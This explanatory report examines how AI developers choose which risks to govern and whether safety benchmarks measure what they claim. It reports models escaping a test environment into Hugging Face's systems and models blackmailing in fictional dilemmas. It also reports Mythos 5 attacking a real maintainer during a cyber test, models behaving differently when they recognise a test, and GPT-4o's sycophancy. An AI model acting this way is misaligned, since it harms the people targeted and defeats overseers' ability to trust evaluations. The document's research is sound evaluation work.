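OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks explain much of what its Preparedness Framework leaves out. The framework tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Capability tests must be able to closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

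A lasting fall in junior hiring could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so it might well meet the framework's severity criterion, though it would not meet SB 53's. The framework would still exclude it as too hard to measure, because no capability test closely tracks what employers will do. It would probably fail the last criterion as well, since it would develop over years and governments could respond with training or subsidies.

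Companies do study such harms elsewhere. In a separate 2025 account of its approach, Anthropic lists economic and societal impacts among the five kinds of harm it considers. But it sets no capability thresholds for these impacts, so no measured value would require it to hold back a model because of them.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI once had a threshold for a risk to public debate. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk for persuasion and low risk for the other three. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards.

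OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework removed the persuasion category. OpenAI said it did this because persuasion did not fit the new criteria for severe harm and because many of its dangers called for society-wide solutions. It planned to handle persuasion outside the framework, through rules against political manipulation, limits on using its products for campaigning and lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and work on labels that show where content comes from.

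There is a good argument for OpenAI's decision to drop the formal rule under which a persuasion result could delay a release. An experiment can show that a model writes more convincing text than a campaign worker, but the effect on an election also depends on who sees the text, how often, and what else they read. Monitoring accounts that spread propaganda may well prevent more harm than another persuasion test would. The drawback is that OpenAI put no comparable rule in its place.

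OpenAI brought persuasion back in a weaker form thirteen months later, in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. By then the EU's Code had made harmful manipulation one of its four required risks. The framework covers manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples, but sets no tiers for it, while cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control have three each. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and again argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The omission is hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets signatories omit tiers only for risks outside the required four.

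Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold shows that a developer can write one, although a phrase such as "substantially change beliefs" leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment. OpenAI has kept persuasion out of its main framework, the Preparedness Framework. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it would revisit the framework. The company was responding to a security failure in the summer of 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

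### What auditors will examine under the White House accord

Similar security failures shaped the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US administration's name for AI. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into other systems.
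2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The auditor therefore examines the controls, and the controls deal with the model. An auditor could do this job perfectly without asking how the model had affected employment or trust in the news. The accord allows such questions, but none of its four layers requires them.

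The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The audits have no completion deadline. The commitments are voluntary, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called them "morally binding".

Anthropic's plans suggest how deep the audits might go. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, will have access to the company similar to an employee's and will publish their risk assessments. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. Such access would remove much of the secrecy that has limited independent testing, but it would add little about effects that Anthropic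 can't observe from the inside.

Two weeks before the accord, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warned of this kind of outcome in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. It argued that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

### Who decides which harms count

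Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, object more generally to treating risk as an objective property of a model. They argue that what looks objective follows from people's choices about what to name, measure and address. Companies write lists of risks to set their own priorities and satisfy regulators, and the published lists influence which risks everyone else takes seriously.

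Domino and Weedon use the Hugging Face incident as an example. News reports described a rogue or out-of-control AI. The independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, yet described several human decisions that had contributed to the break-in. Domino and Weedon argue that when people treat the risk as a property of the model, responsibility for it passes to the companies and their technical experts, and questions about rights, accountability and remedies for those affected receive less attention.

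The history of persuasion as a risk category supports the critics. OpenAI dropped it in April 2025 because the company changed its criteria, not because its models had become less persuasive. The criticism applies less well to the whole system, since companies don't write every list of risks. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code after consulting academics and civil society groups as well as developers, and they still settled on four required risks that are mostly about dangerous capabilities. The chosen risks can also be real even though people chose them, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

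Defenders of the current thresholds can reply that a threshold needs something one developer can measure and control. OpenAI can test whether its model finds security flaws, and can delay the release if it does. It can't measure the model's effect on hiring across an economy before release, and if hiring later fell, nobody could easily say how much was due to its model, a rival's model or interest rates. Withholding one model might change nothing, because employers would use another. A rule that held each company responsible for the total effect would punish some companies for what others did, or would never apply to anyone.

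This is a strong argument against using national employment figures to block a model's release, but a weaker one for leaving societal effects out of the rules, because a developer can measure how widely its model is used. The EU's Digital Services Act already bases obligations on the number of users. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their effects on elections, public debate and mental well-being, and must give approved researchers access to data. The user count determines who has to investigate, but it doesn't show that a platform has harmed anyone, just as 10^25 operations don't show that a model is dangerous. A similar rule could require the developer of a widely used model to share usage data with labour economists, without anyone first having to decide how many lost jobs are too many.

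## Whether a safety score tracks the property it names

A rule based on a safety score relies on the score tracking the property it names. The simplest way to test this is to keep a model's replies the same and change only the scorer.

### How much the scorer matters

Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the scorer from each of the five benchmarks based on AI providers' usage policies to all five sets of prompts, which gave 25 combinations.

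The study covered 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models, and six were versions that other developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine. The other three were "abliterated", meaning someone had altered them to remove most refusals. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so differences between their scores could not come from the models' behaviour.

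The scorers differed most on replies to ForbiddenQuestions' prompts. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer counted 97.4% of the replies as unsafe, while StrongREJECT's counted about 45% of the same replies, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. Someone who saw only the highest and lowest figures could easily think they described very different groups of models.

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave very high unsafe rates even on the other benchmarks' prompts, so the ForbiddenQuestions prompts were not the main cause of the high rates. The scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, which overstates harm and makes models hard to tell apart. JailbreakBench's scorer could understate harm, because it passes a reply without specific harmful details even if the reply encourages someone to cause harm.

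Overall, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because only eight of the 13 models showed the pattern and the gap was narrower for ordinary chat models.

Scorers with strict, explicit rules gave steadier results. JailbreakBench's unsafe rates varied by 0.056 on average from one prompt set to another, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's.

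Judge models can also react to features unrelated to harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an earlier study in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

The choice of benchmark matters most when comparing mid-ranked models. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models, which had been altered to stop refusing, were always among the four least safe. One model trained for finance moved across nine of the 13 places, depending on which prompts and scorer were used. A buyer hardly needs a benchmark to distrust an abliterated model, but might well need one to choose between two finance models.

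Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked convergent and discriminant validity for each harm category. If the benchmarks all measure privacy, for example, the models' privacy rankings on two benchmarks should agree more closely than their privacy and fraud rankings on one benchmark. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
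|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the top four categories pass this test, all narrowly. For hate, political campaigning and privacy, a model's rank depends more on which benchmark is used than on the harm. The scorers disagreed most about borderline replies, such as a general explanation of how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Hate and political campaigning bear more obviously on public debate than fraud does, so these benchmarks agree least on some of the categories closest to societal harm.

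This analysis is exploratory. Two benchmarks can use the same label for quite different prompts, and 13 models is a small sample. The four ordinary chat models have only seven to nine billion parameters, so the effects could be larger or smaller for the most advanced commercial models. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the judge model from the effect of its rubric or cut-off.

### Whether refusal is one property

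Even with a single trusted scorer, a score can blend several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* looks for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests behind the scores on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted by Stanford University. Four of the leaderboard's five datasets might measure such a tendency. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. These three datasets can no longer distinguish between the models on the leaderboard, though they might still distinguish between weaker ones. This is called saturation, and it is common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

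The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to study. The researchers analysed 81 models' results on 398 items using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is:

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability. If a single tendency drives all the responses, one value of θ for each model should predict them well.

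The researchers used four fifths of the responses to predict the remaining fifth. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most. The best version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, and a version with three abilities lowered this to 0.258. The three abilities covered direct harmful requests, requests set within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

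Copyright differed most from the other categories. Models' abilities on direct requests and on longer scenarios correlated at 0.785, but they correlated with the copyright ability at only 0.451 and 0.603. This is probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that memorised few novels could therefore get a better "refusal" score. When the researchers removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted the responses slightly better than one, but the researchers don't treat this smaller difference as proof of two separate properties.

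Combining different types of request into one score can also affect comparisons between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, the researchers found 13 items on which one company's models were more likely to pass. When they scored the three types of request separately, only one such item remained. Much of the apparent difference between the companies may therefore come from combining unlike items, though the companies may still differ in particular areas.

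A blended score can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but it can't show that one model is better than another at refusing a particular kind of request.

The audit has its own measurement problems. It used only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and models from one company share much of their training. The researchers counted a reply as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it full marks. HarmBench's original scorer might produce a different pattern, because the choice of scorer mattered so much in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment.

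Tests of ability have similar problems. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025 and, according to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, found that nearly all had weaknesses in how they defined a concept, measured it or supported their claims. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a one-point difference is real or noise.

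### Overlap with general capability

A safety score may also rise simply because a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check for this using the chat models of the time. They gathered 26 models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put each test on the same scale. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position along it served as its capability score. Finally, they measured how closely the models' order on this score matched their order on each safety benchmark:

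capability correlation = rank correlation (capability score, safety score)

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.815, and that the capability tests in their own study had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

Developers and researchers used two popular measures of human preference as evidence of alignment. MT-Bench, which has AI models grade replies to 80 multi-turn questions, had a correlation of 0.787 with capability and 0.798 with training compute. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, had correlations of 0.621 and 0.615. MT-Bench was as strongly correlated with capability as an ordinary test of reasoning. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher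 score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The EU AI Act treats a large amount of training compute as a sign of possible danger, but the same compute would tend to improve a model's score on a preference test like MT-Bench.

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability adds little to what capability tests already show, though it may still measure something relevant to safety. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems should cause fewer random accidents, even though they could do more damage if misused. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

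In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined the same question for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge.

How much a safety benchmark overlaps with general capability can depend on how it turns a model's verdicts into a score. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe behavior in 571 records of agents at work. Across 20 models, its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general capability. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels as harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16, although it came from the same verdicts.

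More capable models can also do worse on a safety test. Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those with higher capability scores tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour). When the team enlarged the sample to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though the data were too uncertain to establish that it had changed. Findings about the overlap between safety and capability may therefore hold only for the models sampled, which is another reason not to assume that the 2024 figures describe current models.

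### A judge that always answers "unsafe"

R-Judge's main score has a more basic flaw. It is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a judge's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the judge catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a judge answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything, and let π be the share of records that really are unsafe. The judge catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its verdicts are correct only for the unsafe records, so its precision is π. Substituting these values gives:

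F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a judge that labels every record unsafe without reading it gets an F1 score of 1.054 / 1.527, or 0.690. Wang and colleagues compared this with the scores of the 21 models that gave enough valid answers. Five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model, but its F1 score was only 0.702.

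This happens because F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. The score also depends on the mix of records. If 90% were unsafe, the judge that reads nothing would score 0.947. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe ones, which would give that judge 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Statisticians already knew this about F1, as Wang and colleagues point out, but R-Judge still used it as its main score.

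The flaw could affect other benchmarks, because R-Judge tests the skill a scorer needs. A developer who used F1 to choose a judge model might pick one that flags nearly everything, much as the ForbiddenQuestions scorer does.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether one agent-safety score can stand in for another when a developer chooses a model. Eighteen models completed three of the benchmarks: R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent. AgentHarm measures how far an agent gets with harmful tasks, and InjecAgent measures resistance to instructions an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. The models ranked very differently on each benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but it resisted only about a third of the attacks in InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless.

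AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything. The same model might look less safe on this benchmark if its developer made it more competent.

Wang and colleagues stress that disagreement among these benchmarks doesn't make any of them invalid. Recognising danger in a record, resisting planted instructions and declining harmful work are different behaviours, and a model can be good at one and bad at another, so no single score measures a model's safety as a whole. Disagreement among the five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied is more troubling, because those benchmarks base their definitions of harm on much the same policies and share category names such as privacy.

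Comparing only a few models can also produce a correlation by chance. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Announcements of new models commonly compare half a dozen models, and such a comparison could easily mislead in the same way.

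After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between any of the three safety scores and success at ordinary customer-service tasks. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it may have missed moderate ones. The one strong result was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks among 19 models, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour but doesn't show whether it measures other kinds of safety. The study did not measure harm to real people.

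### Goodhart's law and training to the test

So far, the problems would exist even if nobody tried to improve a score. Goodhart's law, which originated in economic policy, concerns what happens when people do try: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *EvalSafetyGap* applies the idea to AI evaluation and draws on a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart:

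- Regressional: every score includes some luck, so the best of many candidates was probably lucky as well as good.
- Extremal: a relation that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones. A model that refuses more dangerous requests is safer up to a point, but one that refuses nearly everything may turn away a user who needs first aid.
- Causal: someone changes the score without changing whatever used to connect it to the goal.
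- Adversarial: someone with a different goal learns how the measure works and exploits it.

Score inflation can also be accidental. Test questions often end up on the internet and then in training data, a problem called contamination, so a model may have been trained on the questions used to test it. Finding out which mechanism caused a gap between score and goal usually takes an experiment in which researchers know how the model was trained, because the gap alone isn't enough to tell.

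Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report such an experiment at Anthropic. The company had found that its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In the researchers' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% across three types of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

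The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained the model on those. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%, and using almost three times as much training data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on cases similar to the test nearly eliminated the problem on the test itself, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

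Kutasov and colleagues then tried training data that looked much less like the test. In these conversations a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has nothing to gain from misbehaving. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the best result on the original test, which had taken about 85 million tokens. It also produced the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

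Two models could both score about 1% on the test and still behave differently elsewhere. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know what the developer trained on. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider training on test-like cases sensible for a narrow problem, such as one known jailbreak, because the test then covers most of the problem. Their audits are also proxies, covering a limited set of situations. The experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, so other companies might get different results.

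### When models recognise a test

A score can also mislead if a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated this after a security incident in July 2026. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

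During the incident, the model's written reasoning described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident offline to find out whether this mistake explained the attack. They started just before the model submitted the malicious code, using the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some trials they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

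With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

A benchmark of direct questions would have rated this model's judgement highly, but what the model said about an attack was a poor predictor of what it did during a long task. Five of the six other models in the experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between statements and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the seven models.

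The remaining model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. This may be an improvement, but the model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be undergoing an alignment test. Models that mention such a test generally don't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues think this could explain part of the difference. If so, the attack rate of zero understates what the model might do when nothing suggests a test. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it identified the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

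Recognising a test could also make a model seem more dangerous than it is, because a model that correctly concludes that nobody is real might do things in a simulation that it would not do to actual people. The July incident is still a strong argument against discounting bad behaviour whenever a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 used that justification when its targets were real. It often relied on weak evidence, such as a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the maintainer's project, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model has stated that the setting is simulated.

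## From a model's answers to what people do with them

Most harm depends on who receives a model's reply and what they do with it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle a question about AI safety by examining a model alone.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker's message tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails to a particular person. But such an email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the recipient should open the attached file. Honest colleagues send the same message every day. Only the file is malicious, and the model has no access to it,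 so a developer couldn't make the model refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse to write emails in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary biology, and the hard part is the laboratory work. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise true news stories for someone who then presents them in a misleading way. They cite research on social media which found that true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

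If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a refusal rate can mislead in two ways. A model can pass every test and still write a phishing email, and one that refuses more often may mainly be turning away marketers. They would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also recommend looking for misuse in an account's history, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's purpose than one does.

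They accept that some outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Their clearest example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, where a refusal test measures something very close to the harm. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person shown consented. Many developers block all intimate images anyway, because this restricts legitimate users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

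That correction suggests the question is one of degree. It makes sense for a model to refuse when nearly every use of an output is harmful, or when a single misuse could be so destructive that preventing it justifies turning away many honest users. Complete instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands would meet the second condition even if most people who asked were only curious. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

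The phishing example also assumes the model sees only one request. An AI agent that researches the target, builds the fake login page and sends the email has most of the missing context. Some harm involves no malicious user, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise AISI had set. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures.

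They also exclude people's overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think it makes sense to study models. But even for medical advice, testing the model alone can lead to badly wrong predictions about what its users will do.

### Good medical answers, poor decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

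The Oxford-led team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

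When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, so the chatbots didn't measurably improve or worsen people's decisions about where to seek care.

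The researchers searched the conversations to find out where the correct answers had gone:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

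The first drop came when participants described their symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

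The second drop came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because a list needed only one correct condition to count as correct, and longer lists had more chances to include one.

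Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For some scenarios, the models scored above 80% on the exam questions while their users scored below 20%. Across scenarios, the two sets of scores were largely unrelated.

The researchers also replaced the participants with AI models that played the patient and consulted the same chatbots. The simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right action in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their choices were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were only slightly easier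 for real people when choosing an action, and no easier when naming conditions. The simulation reproduced the medical problem but apparently not the many ways people describe it and misunderstand or ignore the reply.

The participants were imagining their symptoms, and real pain or fear might make people more or less careful. The experiment ran between August and October 2024, with models that are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would also do better. Good follow-up questions from a model could fix much of the first drop, but an exam whose questions contain all the necessary facts would not measure that improvement.

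### High biology scores and a real laboratory

In the medical experiment, tests of the model alone overstated how much it would help people. The same error makes a model look more useful than it is for beneficial tasks, and more dangerous than it is for tasks like making a weapon. Evaluators check for this with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. CSET notes that even these studies measure proxies, since nobody tests whether participants can carry out a biological attack.

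*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a physical laboratory. At the time of the study, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and experimental problem-solving. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

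The tasks represented the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

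This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded that the study could easily have missed an effect that would worry a biosecurity official. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had also predicted a large gap, with 12% succeeding without AI and 27% with it. At the actual success rate, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

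Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

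To explain why people got so much less from the models than the benchmark scores implied, Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Much laboratory skill is also physical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the cell task, people who used the models more did no better. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models were less helpful, while the group without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

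The models in this trial are from the generation of Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A newer model might make fewer errors in the DNA task, where wrong answers held people back, and people are getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, the trial supplied a working laboratory and simplified some tasks, which removed obstacles that a real attacker would face.

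The trial is more relevant to OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which concerns novices, than to Anthropic's, which concerns people with some technical training. People with that training might be better at spotting a model's mistakes, so a trial with novices could understate how much a model would help them.

### What user ratings missed

Testing with real users brings a measurement closer to harm, but only if it records the right thing about them. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people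 were using ChatGPT each week.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with questions on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

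Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. The company went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

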